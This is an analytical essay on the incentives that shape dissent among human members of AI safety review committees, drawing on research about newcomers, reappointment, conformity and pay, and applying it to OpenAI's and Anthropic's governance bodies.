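The psychologists Richard Moreland and John Levine described joining a group as a process in which the group keeps assessing whether the newcomer is useful and committed, while she keeps assessing whether membership is worthwhile for her. Each also tries to change the other. Moreland and Levine called the newcomer's adaptation to the group assimilation and the group's adaptation to her accommodation. She becomes a full member once both sides are committed enough.

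A new reviewer has a reason to agree at first, because agreement is an easy way to look committed. Kane and Rink (2016), in *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge*, draw on the psychologist Edwin Hollander's older proposal that a group tolerates dissent from a member in proportion to the credit she has built up by making good impressions. Because newcomers have little of this credit, a reviewer may see the committee's habits most clearly when her colleagues are least inclined to listen. By the time she has earned their attention, those habits may look normal to her.

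The response to a newcomer's first objection could have lasting effects. Smith Brain Trust, a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, describes a study of new pairs of supervisors and employees in which early speaking up developed into upward or downward spirals. The supervisors' performance rose or fell with these spirals.

A newcomer may also find that suggestions are received better than objections. The DeGroote School of Business reports that newcomers who produced feasible ideas and promoted themselves got more support from supervisors and were more likely to be offered a permanent job. Burris found in a field study and two experiments that managers rated employees who challenged them as worse performers than employees who spoke up supportively. A reviewer who learns both lessons would offer plenty of ideas for better safeguards and seldom say that a model isn't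 ready. Reissner and colleagues found a similar pattern among the best-settled newcomers they surveyed.

### A first review, one week before launch

Imagine Farah, a virologist, joins a release review a week before the planned launch. Ana, the chair, tells her that the committee welcomes concerns as long as they are "significant". One reviewer in the "license to critique" study held herself to a similar standard.

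Farah reads the test report and notices that the testers gave the model only one attempt at each virology question. Somebody planning an attack would try many times. She thinks there is a 10% chance that repeated attempts would reveal a dangerous ability.

Nobody has told her whether a 10% doubt is significant. If she takes "significant" to mean "probably right", her doubt is far too weak to count. But Ana may only have wanted to stop people arguing about typing errors.

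If repeating the test would take one day and reliably show whether Farah is right, and if releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as losing a day, the test is worth repeating whenever the chance of a problem is above 1%. Farah thinks the chance is 10%, ten times that threshold, but she believes she needs to be 50% sure before she objects.

Her colleagues may be applying the same rule to their own doubts. If five members each hold back a different doubt that has a 10% chance of being right, and the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Few people would approve the model if they saw all five doubts together, even though none looks significant alone.

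If Farah says nothing, the launch goes ahead and perhaps a quiet month follows. She may conclude that her doubt was unimportant. But if a real problem had only a 20% chance of coming to light within a month, the quiet month should lower her estimate only from 10% to about 8%:

**(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 8.2%**

She has also learned nothing about Ana, who never got the chance to say that 10% was plenty. When the next newcomer asks Farah how things work, she will probably repeat that concerns should be significant, and she will have an example of a doubt that seemingly didn't matter.

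If Farah does speak, she will most likely be wrong, since nine in ten doubts of this strength are unfounded. She will therefore probably learn her first lesson from how the committee treats a mistaken objection. Ana might have the test repeated, report that it found nothing, and thank Farah for asking. Farah then knows that a mistake will do her little harm. Or Ana might ask in front of everyone whether the point is really significant, and Farah learns that she needs proof before she speaks.

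The deadline makes a bad reaction harder to interpret. Ana may be curt because she has a week left, and she might have welcomed the same question a month earlier. Farah has only seen Ana in a hurry, so she could easily mistake a reaction to one launch's deadline for a committee rule against asking such questions.

A better briefing would distinguish doubts worth checking from reasons to delay the launch. Ana could ask Farah to mention anything she would check if she had another day, and to estimate roughly how likely a problem is. She could tell Farah that she doesn't need to show that a doubt justifies stopping the launch. She could also give Farah the file on an earlier doubt that turned out to be unfounded, to show her how the committee handled it.

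Ana could brief the others too. In advice from the University of Illinois, the researcher Liu recommends telling a team why a new colleague is joining and what expertise she brings. He also suggests a mentor who has something in common with her. On a committee whose members rarely object, though, a likeable mentor could teach her to keep quiet.

Such a briefing would produce more false alarms. Six doubts like Farah's would take six of the seven days if the committee checked them one after another, and most of the checks would find nothing. Ana would have to either rank them and postpone the launch if too many serious ones remained, or bring Farah in earlier. Nobody appears to have tested such a briefing on a safety committee.

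### When the newcomer changes the group

Farah might also change the committee. Choi and Levine (2004) had teams of a commander and two subordinates monitor a simulated airspace. Each team either chose its strategy or received one from the researchers. After the first shift, the researchers told each team that it had failed or succeeded, then replaced one subordinate with a confederate who proposed a different strategy. Teams were more willing to adopt the newcomer's strategy if they had been told they had failed, and if they hadn't chosen the original strategy themselves.

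A group that has failed has a reason to doubt its methods even before a newcomer objects to them. A safety committee may rarely get such clear feedback, but OpenAI had an unmistakable failure in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, and Paul Christiano joined its Safety and Security Committee two months later. If the directors saw the breach partly as a failure of their own oversight, he joined at a good time to propose changes, but outsiders can't tell whether they saw it that way.

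A group can reject even an obviously better idea. Kane and Rink had 61 groups of three students fold paper sailboats on a small production line. After three rounds, a confederate replaced one member and offered a routine with fewer folds. She spoke either as part of the group ("We should use this better routine") or as an outsider ("You should use this better routine"). The researchers told about half of the groups that she was joining permanently and the others that she would leave after two rounds.

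| Newcomer's position | Groups that adopted her routine when she said "we" | When she said "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 11 of 16 (69%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Temporary | 10 of 15 (67%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |

A permanent newcomer did much better when she spoke as one of the group. For a temporary newcomer, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Kane and Rink's explanation is that a group worries more about whether a colleague will fit in when she is permanent than when she is about to leave. *De invloed van nieuwkomers op teaminnovatie* (Rink and Ellemers, 2009) discusses an earlier series of experiments with consistent results. Groups made more use of what temporary newcomers knew, even though they did not accept them as full members.

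The evidence on length of stay is weaker than this account implies. Across both ways of speaking, groups adopted the routine from 50% of permanent newcomers and 59% of temporary ones, a modest gap for so few groups. "Permanent" newcomers also stayed only for the two remaining rounds. Wording may matter more in practice because it is easy to change. Farah could ask "Should we repeat the test?" instead of telling her colleagues that they should have done it properly, though it is a little unfair that the person with the least standing has to choose her words most carefully.

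Of the 61 groups, 28 kept the slower routine, even though anyone could compare the routines by counting the folds. Groups learn more readily from newcomers when the value of their knowledge is easy to demonstrate, and doubts about a model's safety are usually hard to demonstrate. Recognised expertise may partly compensate for this. Colleagues who know that Farah has spent years working with viruses have a reason to take her 10% figure seriously before anyone repeats the test.

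A newcomer can improve a decision without contributing any new ideas. Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) studied groups of four in which the fourth person arrived about five minutes into the discussion (Kellogg School of Management, 2009). Groups whose newcomer was socially distinct from the others were more likely to solve the problem, but they were less confident in their answer and thought they had worked together less well. In BYU News, Liljenquist said the newcomer's presence caused discomfort but led to a better process.

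A chair who judged Farah's first meeting by how smoothly it went might therefore reach the wrong conclusion. However, the experiment used a problem with a correct answer, which a release decision does not have.

Changes in membership can also make the existing members more productive. In two experiments, Choi and a co-author (2005) found that groups whose membership changed between tasks produced more ideas, and more kinds of ideas, than groups that stayed the same. When a particularly productive newcomer joined, the existing members also became more creative. These groups were only generating ideas, so nobody had to tell a colleague that a plan was unsafe.

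Newcomers might find it easier to question a custom if two arrive together, since neither would be alone in finding it strange. The experiments by Choi and Levine, Kane and Rink, and Phillips and colleagues didn't test this, because each group received a single newcomer. But adding several newcomers at once could leave a committee with too few people who remember why it adopted a rule.

These successes are probably not typical. *Team receptivity to newcomers* (Rink, Kane and colleagues, 2013) reviewed five decades of research and, in Kane and Rink's summary, concluded that groups use newcomers' knowledge relatively rarely. The review separates accepting a newcomer from using what she knows, so a committee could like Farah and still ignore her advice. *Learning From the Diverse Perspectives and Voice of Newcomers* (Zhan) studied 160 teams and found that newcomers who spoke up improved their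 team's performance only under certain conditions, which depended on the person, the team and the organisation.

### Prestige at AI organisations

Very little public evidence shows how AI developers prepare new committee members or how much a colleague's fame or seniority affects what newcomers say. The Institute for Classical Dialogue has asked junior and mid-level staff at AI safety organisations to take a four-minute survey on the subject. Its announcement describes a junior researcher sitting opposite someone whose papers she studied at university and suggests that she may keep quiet for fear of looking naive.

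This is plausible and would be a particular problem in a field where a few well-known researchers wrote much of what newcomers read. But the announcement is a call for participants and contains no results. It also names organisations such as METR and Apollo, which test models from outside, so even a good response might reveal little about a committee inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

Without waiting for such research, a company could privately ask each member of its safety committee how likely a problem has to be before it is worth mentioning. If the chair answers 1% and the newest member answers 50%, the briefing has failed, and the chair can correct it before the next review.

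## Length of term, power of removal and pay

If Farah, the virologist in the imagined release review, objects to a launch, whoever appoints the committee might not renew her seat. Her manager, who may have nothing to do with the committee, might pass her over for promotion. If she leaves the company, she could lose shares that make up much of her pay. Different people may control her seat, promotion and shares, so a rule that protects her seat might not protect her salary.

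People tend to lump together several parts of a seat's security as "tenure": how long a member has served, how long she has left, whether she can serve again, and who can remove her. Suppose two members have each served two years and have a month left. If one is leaving for good and the other hopes the chief executive will reappoint her, only the second has a reason to keep the chief executive happy.

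### The hope of reappointment

Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to disclose how their independent directors vote, which boards elsewhere usually keep private. These directors serve three-year terms and may serve only two at the same company, so only those in their first term can hope for another.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, searched company reports from 2004 to 2012 for proposals on which at least one independent director had abstained or voted against. They found 859 such proposals at 285 companies. Dissent occurred at roughly 0.6% of board meetings, and usually only one director dissented.

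Dissenting seemed to put a director's seat at risk. Companies reappointed 44.6% of the directors who dissented and 55.6% of those who didn't, although some dissenters may have wanted to leave. Jiang and colleagues also compared directors who had split over the same proposal. On average, 34% of them dissented, and first-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to do so than second-term colleagues.

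Differences between companies can't explain why second-term directors objected more, because the directors were considering the same proposal on the same board. The gap remained when Jiang and colleagues allowed for experience as a director in the industry, which suggests that it wasn't simply a result of second-term directors knowing more and spotting more problems. If companies reappoint fewer dissenters, the directors who reach a second term should be relatively docile, so selection should, if anything, have narrowed the gap.

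The pattern looks different across companies. When Jiang and colleagues expanded their sample to include similar companies where nobody had dissented, first-term directors were, if anything, slightly more likely to dissent. The researchers suggest that managers avoid putting dubious proposals to directors who are ready to oppose them. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. If it is right, counting objections would be a poor way to judge a safety committee, because a committee known for boldness might seldom need to object.

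Chinese directors could also gain from dissenting. Although 92% of the disputed proposals passed, dissenters later gained more seats on other companies' boards, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. Other companies could reward them because their votes were public. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) are anonymous, so a member who objects may risk her seat with little prospect of impressing anyone outside the company.

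By contrast, the hope of reappointment may have made people at the Bank of England bolder. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, has five members from inside the Bank and four outside experts, whom the government appoints for renewable three-year terms. In January 2000 Willem Buiter, one of the outside members, argued publicly that outsiders should serve only one term. The government did not reappoint any of the original outside members, and a second term looked unlikely until Stephen Nickell received one in early 2003.

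Hansen and McMahon (2010), in *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?*, used this interval as a natural experiment. In their model, a member combines what financial markets expect with a private signal, and the noisier the signal, the more closely her vote follows the markets. For outsiders in their first year, the estimated noise (the signal's standard deviation) was 0.88 when reappointment was likely and 2.70 when it was unlikely. New outsiders therefore departed from market opinion more when reappointment was likely, while insiders showed no such change.

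Hansen and McMahon think new outsiders exaggerated their independence because the government had hired them for their fresh thinking. The evidence is thin, since the difference is significant only at the 10% level and the sample included just 14 outsiders. Their earlier paper, *Delayed Doves MPC Voting Behaviour of Externals*, found no difference between members who knew they could return and members who believed they couldn't. But it may have missed this kind of disagreement because it concentrated on average votes.

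The Chinese and British results are compatible if members do what they think will please the person who renews their term. In China, managers or large shareholders often nominate independent directors, so agreeing was presumably the safest way to keep a seat. An outside member in Britain could impress the government by disagreeing with the markets. If OpenAI's leadership visibly renewed SAG members who had delayed a launch, yearly renewal could even encourage objections. But some of those objections might be worthless, because a member could object just to look independent.

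Until 2010, judges of the European Court of Human Rights could seek another term, which gave them a reason to please the countries that had nominated them. They now serve a single nine-year term, according to the court's *Composition of the Court*. After the change, judges were less inclined to favour their own countries when they voted. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that they also wrote more separate opinions, including more that criticised the countries that had appointed them.

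The ban on reappointment applied immediately to judges already on the Court, so the appointment of bolder judges can't fully explain the effect. But the reform also lengthened terms from six years to nine, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the longer terms and how much from ending reappointment.

*Shaping the Bench* disputes the belief that renewable terms weaken judges' independence. It uses data on every potential reappointment to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where judges vote in secret. Governments took ideology into account, but they also valued influential judges, and reappointment remained common. This is only partly reassuring, because a judge still has a reason to be careful if her government might drop her over her ideology, even if governments seldom do so.

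### Experience and its limits

Length of service could matter even if nobody worried about renewal, because a member who has reviewed ten models is more likely to recognise a weak test. In *Zombie board*, Huang and Hilary (2018) studied 2,222 American companies between 1998 and 2010, measuring each company's value by Tobin's Q, which compares its market value with its assets. Value was highest when outside directors had served for about ten years on average. Huang and Hilary interpret this as evidence that directors learn on the job, but that their growing closeness to management eventually outweighs what they have learned.

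The effect is small. Raising average board tenure from five years to seven increased the predicted Tobin's Q from 1.697 to 1.720, or 2.7% of a standard deviation. Compared with firms whose boards averaged between 8 and 11 years, Tobin's Q was lower by 4.3% of a standard deviation at firms with shorter average tenure and by 9.7% at firms with longer average tenure.

Poor performance might also cause long service, since a struggling company may have trouble attracting new directors. Huang and Hilary therefore identified 151 outside directors who had died suddenly. When a death moved a board's average length of service further from the best-performing level, the company's shares did 1.4% worse than expected over three days, and when it moved the average closer, they did 1% better. This makes it more likely that length of service itself affects a company's value, or at least that investors think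 so.

Company value is a poor measure of dissent, because a company can gain value without any director objecting to anything. Two of the more detailed results seem more useful. Short service did the most harm at companies that outsiders found hard to understand, and long service usually did the most harm under powerful chief executives, such as founders. Both descriptions arguably fit the leading AI developers. But the SAG dates only from December 2023, so none of its members can have served for more than about three years, and inexperience is probably the greater risk for now.

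Experience also changed how outsiders voted at the Bank of England. Hansen and McMahon found that outsiders in their first year were about as willing as insiders to raise interest rates, while those who had served longer favoured lower rates. The results were the same when they used a cutoff of 9 or 18 months. The outsiders did not seem to have become better at reading the economy, so their views on policy had apparently changed. If the government had replaced them every year, the committee would have heard much less of this disagreement.

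Members' individual character may matter more than their terms, removal or pay. *Decade of dissent*, which covers the same committee's first ten years, found that career experience had a negligible effect on dissent, but that lasting differences between members had some effect. A company with excellent rules about terms might still see little dissent if it appoints timid people.

### Time left and the power to end it

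Objecting may feel safer when a relationship is about to end. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, a study of Chinese listed companies by Ma and Khanna, found that directors were more likely to dissent in the 60 days before the board's chair left, and also once the chair who had appointed them had gone. They may have felt they no longer owed anyone their support. But a company in trouble may lose its chair and also give directors more to object to, so the timing alone doesn't prove that directors felt freer.

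More time left in office protects a member only if nobody can cut it short. A judge with eight years left can displease the government that nominated her because it cannot dismiss her. But if a chief executive can dismiss committee members at any time, a member with eight years left has more to lose by dissenting than a colleague who is leaving next month.

Choosing the length of a term involves a trade-off between experience and independence. Suppose a committee spreads its appointments evenly over time and nobody serves twice:

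| Length of the single term | Members in their first year | Average time served |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 6 months |
| 3 years | 33% | 1.5 years |
| 5 years | 20% | 2.5 years |
| 9 years | 11% | 4.5 years |

With one-year terms, a company can keep experienced members only by reappointing them, which makes them dependent on whoever makes the appointments. If members instead served single three-year terms, two-thirds of the committee would have at least a year's experience and nobody would need to seek renewal.

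A nine-year term would give members more experience, but they might spend the later years defending their earlier decisions. A colleague of Farah's who had accepted one-attempt tests in six reviews would find it awkward to admit in the seventh that one attempt had never been enough. New members also bring more current knowledge, which matters because tests in this field can become outdated within months.

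### Terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

The SAG's one-year terms date from the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under that version, leadership would consult the board on appointments and could reappoint members to preserve knowledge and experience.

The chair's role rotates too. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years and had led the group for two months. An OpenAI spokesperson said she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work".

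So a SAG member is in a similar position to a first-term Chinese director, except that renewal comes up every year instead of every three. The 2023 framework doesn't specify whether leadership can remove a member before the year is over, but with such a short term, leadership could wait for it to end.

Members of the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) have more protection from the chief executive, because they are directors and he isn't their manager. OpenAI does not appear to have published how long they serve on the committee or who can remove them from it. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, and if OpenAI's does, a majority of directors could take a persistent objector off the SSC while leaving her on the board. Altman left the SSC in 2024, which made it more independent of management. OpenAI's spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked about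 his departure, and a director's removal could presumably go unexplained too.

Anthropic's trustees have equally short terms but are renewed differently. When the company announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms, elect future trustees themselves, and have no financial stake in Anthropic. A trustee who wants to stay therefore has to keep the confidence of the other trustees rather than the chief executive. Anthropic also said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, so the trustees are not fully protected from the company's owners.

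The trustees choose directors and do not review individual models, so their terms are weak evidence of how safe an Anthropic employee would feel opposing a release. Comparable information about reviewers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta is even harder to find.

### The job outside the committee

Even a long, non-renewable term would not fully protect a SAG member, because the group consists of OpenAI leaders who have other work at the company. An executive whose launch she delayed might later have a say in her budget, promotion or bonus, even if he couldn't remove her from the group.

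Suppose Farah values her committee seat at 5 and her job at 100. Objecting makes her 11 percentage points less likely to keep the seat, the gap Jiang and colleagues found among Chinese directors, and one point more likely to lose her job. Her expected loss is then 0.11 × 5 = 0.55 for the seat and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the job, so guaranteeing her seat would remove only about a third of the total. Apart from the 11 points, these numbers are invented, but most employees surely care more about their job than about a committee seat.

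A company could extend the protection to a member's job. For example, it could have someone unconnected with the product assess her performance while she serves and for a year or two afterwards. A future manager could still hear that she was difficult, though, and it would be hard to prove that a missed promotion was linked to an objection.

It might also help if members had something to lose by keeping quiet. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* reports that Chinese independent directors were more likely to vote against management after seeing another director in their network penalized for negligence. SAG members do not appear to face any comparable personal penalty for letting a dangerous model through. But creating one could encourage people to object just to protect themselves, and it would be harsh on members who can only advise.

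### Shares and exit agreements

Much of the pay at AI developers comes as equity, a stake in the company that usually vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. Someone who leaves normally keeps what has vested but gives up the rest, which makes resigning expensive. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI also risked losing their vested equity.

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms that month. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement clause). The agreement also forbade them to disclose that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

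Altman said publicly that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said the provision should never have been in the documents, he hadn't known about it, and he was embarrassed. Vox then published papers from the holding company that managed employees' equity. The papers, which Altman had signed, gave the company broad powers to cancel equity or block its sale. His signature shows that he formally approved the terms, but he may not have known what they were, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

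Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Access to share sales was a related worry, because OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly and former staff could usually sell only when the company arranged a sale and let them take part. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI would give former and current employees equal access to these sales.

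OpenAI's power to cancel equity could have discouraged criticism even if the company never used it. Someone with $2 million in vested equity who thought they had a 5% chance of losing it if they criticised OpenAI would face an expected loss of $100,000.

OpenAI's agreements restricted what people could say after leaving, which could have weakened a committee member's position in meetings even though the agreements did not directly punish her for objecting. A threat to resign is less convincing from someone who can't afford to leave, and it puts less pressure on the company if she can't explain her reasons afterwards. No public evidence shows that a member of an OpenAI safety committee withheld a doubt because of the agreements, but the agreements would also have discouraged former members from providing such evidence.

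Only part of what staff sign today is public. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy on raising concerns in January 2026, it said it prohibits retaliation and that employees may report to government agencies. It also said confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The announcement doesn't mention equity or non-disparagement. So a former reviewer might be free to call a release reckless but unable to describe the test result that convinced her.

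Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company was removing them from its standard agreements. He added that people who had already signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. Neither company appears to have published its current equity contracts, so outsiders can't check whether a reviewer who resigns over a release would lose anything beyond her unvested shares.

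## Insiders, outsiders and allies on a committee

A reviewer who owns no shares in a developer and has no manager there can oppose a release without worrying about its share price or a boss. She may still hate being the only one to object. Whether she has an ally depends on who else sits on the committee, and experiments since the 1950s suggest that even one makes objecting much easier.

### What one ally changes

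The psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of male college students a line and asked which of three others had the same length. People judging without pressure were wrong less than 1% of the time. Only one person in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all called out the same wrong answer. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that his 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

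In Asch's experiments, a single opponent barely swayed participants. Participants erred 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities made little further difference. When one of Asch's confederates broke the majority's unanimity by giving the right answer, participants made only a quarter as many mistakes.

In another version, the ally disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off than theirs, and participants' errors still fell to 9%. On a safety committee, a colleague who complains about the cybersecurity tests might therefore make it easier for Farah, the imaginary virologist, to question the biology tests, even if his complaint is mistaken.

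Asch also had some allies switch to the majority after six rounds, and the majority regained its influence. When an ally instead made an excuse and left the room, errors rose less. If committees work the same way, a reviewer whose only ally resigns is better off than one whose ally gives in.

The exact percentages come from American students in the 1950s who had nothing at stake. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 such experiments from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since Asch's time. Asch's participants could also see the right answer, whereas a committee member facing a hard question may have good reason to follow her colleagues.

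A committee's composition affects how likely an objector is to find an ally. Suppose one member of a five-person committee objects, and her colleagues decide independently whether to back her. Each colleague who works for the company has a 10% chance of backing her, and each colleague from outside has a 40% chance. These percentages are invented.

| The objector's four colleagues | Calculation | Chance that at least one backs her |
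|---|---|---|
| Four insiders | 1 − 0.9⁴ | 34% |
| Three insiders and one outsider | 1 − 0.9³ × 0.6 | 56% |
| Two insiders and two outsiders | 1 − 0.9² × 0.6² | 71% |
| Four outsiders | 1 − 0.6⁴ | 87% |

The first outsider adds 22 percentage points and the second adds 15, so a company could get much of the benefit while keeping most of its own experts on the committee. The 40% figure is doubtful, though, because an outsider who doesn't understand the biology may have no basis for backing a virologist, even if he feels free to.

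### Genuine and assigned dissent

A company could try to guarantee some opposition by appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the majority. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who believe what they argue. They tested three versions of the advocate. In one, the group didn't know her real view. In the other two, the group knew either that she believed her assigned case or that she didn't. Groups with an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of these advocates.

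Even an advocate who believed her own case did less good once everyone knew she was playing a role. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, a related experiment from the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the opinion they already held.

One possible reason is that a committee learns nothing about a reviewer's own judgement from an objection she was assigned to make. Suppose a committee thinks a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a sincere reviewer objects to 70% of unsafe models and 30% of safe ones. Her objection should raise the committee's estimate to about 21%. A devil's advocate objects to every model, so the committee should change its estimate only in response to her arguments, which she may have had to invent.

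The role has advantages, though. It is hard to resent someone for an objection the chair told her to make. Schwenk (1990) pooled experiments on the technique and found that it led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. An appointed critic is probably better than none, but a chair who has one shouldn't assume she has heard her colleagues' real doubts.

### How large a minority has to be

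*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola et al., 2018) tested how many committed people it takes to overturn a custom that everyone else follows. The researchers set up ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, including confederates. In each round, members met in pairs and each proposed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't.

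Once a group had settled on a name, the confederates, who made up between 15% and 35% of each group, began insisting on a different one. They could win over most of the group if they made up at least 25% of it, but smaller minorities failed.

The experiment doesn't show that a safety committee needs one dissenter in every four members. Its players were paid to agree on a name and had no other reason to prefer one, so a player who kept meeting confederates gained by switching. A reviewer who thinks a model is dangerous has a reason to hold out even if all her colleagues disagree. The players also had no chair or boss. On an advisory body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), dissenters could persuade every other member and still see the company's leadership reject their recommendation.

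The figure of 25% is hard to apply to a small committee, since one member of five is 20% and two are 40%. The confederates also never changed their minds, which helped them win. The same stubbornness would be a fault in a reviewer, who ought to drop her objection if a repeated test finds nothing wrong.

The experiment is more relevant to a committee's habits than to its verdicts. Custom partly determines whether members ask how many attempts a model had at each test question, and a few people who always ask might make it normal to do so. Nobody appears to have measured how many people this would take.

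### How independent directors behave

Directors face a harder choice than Asch's students did, because they have positions to protect and will see one another again. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analyzes minutes from the boards and board committees of 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a substantial stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only about 3% of issues, and they were presented with just one option on 99% of issues.

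Besides openly disagreeing, these directors asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took some initiative of their own on about 8%. In 63% of meetings, a board did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive. A committee member can slow a launch by asking for another test without opposing the launch, so counting only hostile votes would understate a committee's influence. The minutes can't show how many directors had doubts but asked for nothing.

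Directors who are independent of management can still face pressure from other directors. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors in Line*, surveyed directors and chief executives at large American companies about four changes that threatened managers' power. These were separating the jobs of chair and chief executive, creating an independent nominating committee, dismissing a chief executive, and repealing a poison pill (a defence against hostile takeovers). Directors who had taken part in such changes at one company were more likely to face social exclusion on other boards, where colleagues might leave them out of informal discussions or stop asking for their opinion. Those who were excluded were then less likely to take part in such changes again.

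An outside director may therefore risk little money by opposing her colleagues but lose standing among people whose company she values. The leading AI developers, their investors and the safety organisations around them also form a fairly small community, but it is unknown whether its members punish dissenting directors in the same way.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI (2024) announced the first nine members of its board-level Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, six of them worked for the company. They were Altman and five people under him: the chief scientist and the heads of Preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security.

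The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days. The team heads knew these better than anyone, but they were partly judging their own work, and doing it in front of their boss.

The staff members had also taken Altman's side when the board dismissed him in November 2023. Observer reported that two of them, Jakub Pachocki and Aleksander Mądry, publicly resigned at the time, and that the other three signed a letter in which more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless he returned. The five could still have opposed one of his launches. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Observer she didn't expect other members to have "anywhere close to an equal voice".

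In September 2024, Altman left the committee. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, named four members, none of whom worked for OpenAI:

| Date | Members | OpenAI staff among them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman, Aleksander Mądry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight, Jakub Pachocki | 6 of 9 |
| June 2024 | The same nine and Paul Nakasone | 6 of 10 |
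| September 2024 | Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | 0 of 4 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins, with Kolter still in the chair | Christiano is a former employee |

According to Morris, the new committee could supervise safety evaluations and delay launches until the company had dealt with its concerns. Those powers are stronger than making recommendations, although OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the full Board the power to reverse a decision.

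After OpenAI's employees left its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, the remaining members could object without contradicting their employer, but they had lost the colleagues best able to tell them when a test was weak. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. If management reported that a biology test was adequate, most of them would have had to trust the report or ask someone else.

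Christiano's appointment partly fills this gap. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, says he led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government. He knows from experience how the company's researchers work, and he no longer depends on its managers for promotion.

The Foundation's announcement praises people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Such announcements are meant to reassure the public, but this one could also make it awkward for other directors to complain when Christiano challenges something. His formal power is limited because he can vote on the Foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the business the Foundation controls.

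If Christiano, a respected specialist, raises a doubt about a test, another director who is vaguely uneasy about it might find it easier to say so. But if he seems satisfied, she may decide that her unease isn't worth mentioning.

### Advisers whom OpenAI overruled

A company can overrule its outside advisers even when they all agree. OpenAI has a well-being advisory council whose members come from fields such as psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes how the council met the company in January 2026 to discuss "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. The advisers had already expressed strong reservations, and OpenAI had decided to go ahead anyway.

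According to people familiar with the meeting, the advisers were unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors could get access to it. One mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with it.

The worry about minors had some support inside the company. At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would have treated about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 as adults.

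OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that adult mode would produce only text, which she described as smut rather than pornography. She said the age system performed about as well as others in the industry but would never be foolproof. She also said the company trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users. OpenAI had also hired mental health experts and planned to monitor the long-term effects.

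OpenAI later delayed the launch, saying that other products had priority. The Journal's sources said that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed. In explaining the delay, neither the company nor the sources credited the council. OpenAI still intended to release the feature eventually.

These advisers dealt with users' mental health, and their advice may have carried less weight than a catastrophic-risk finding from the SAG would. They had allies, spoke plainly and, as far as anyone has reported, suffered no penalty, but they had no power over the decision. The public learned of their objection only because someone talked to a newspaper.

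### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months while employed by another organisation, so they should see more than an adviser who attends occasional meetings. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help "protect against blind spots".

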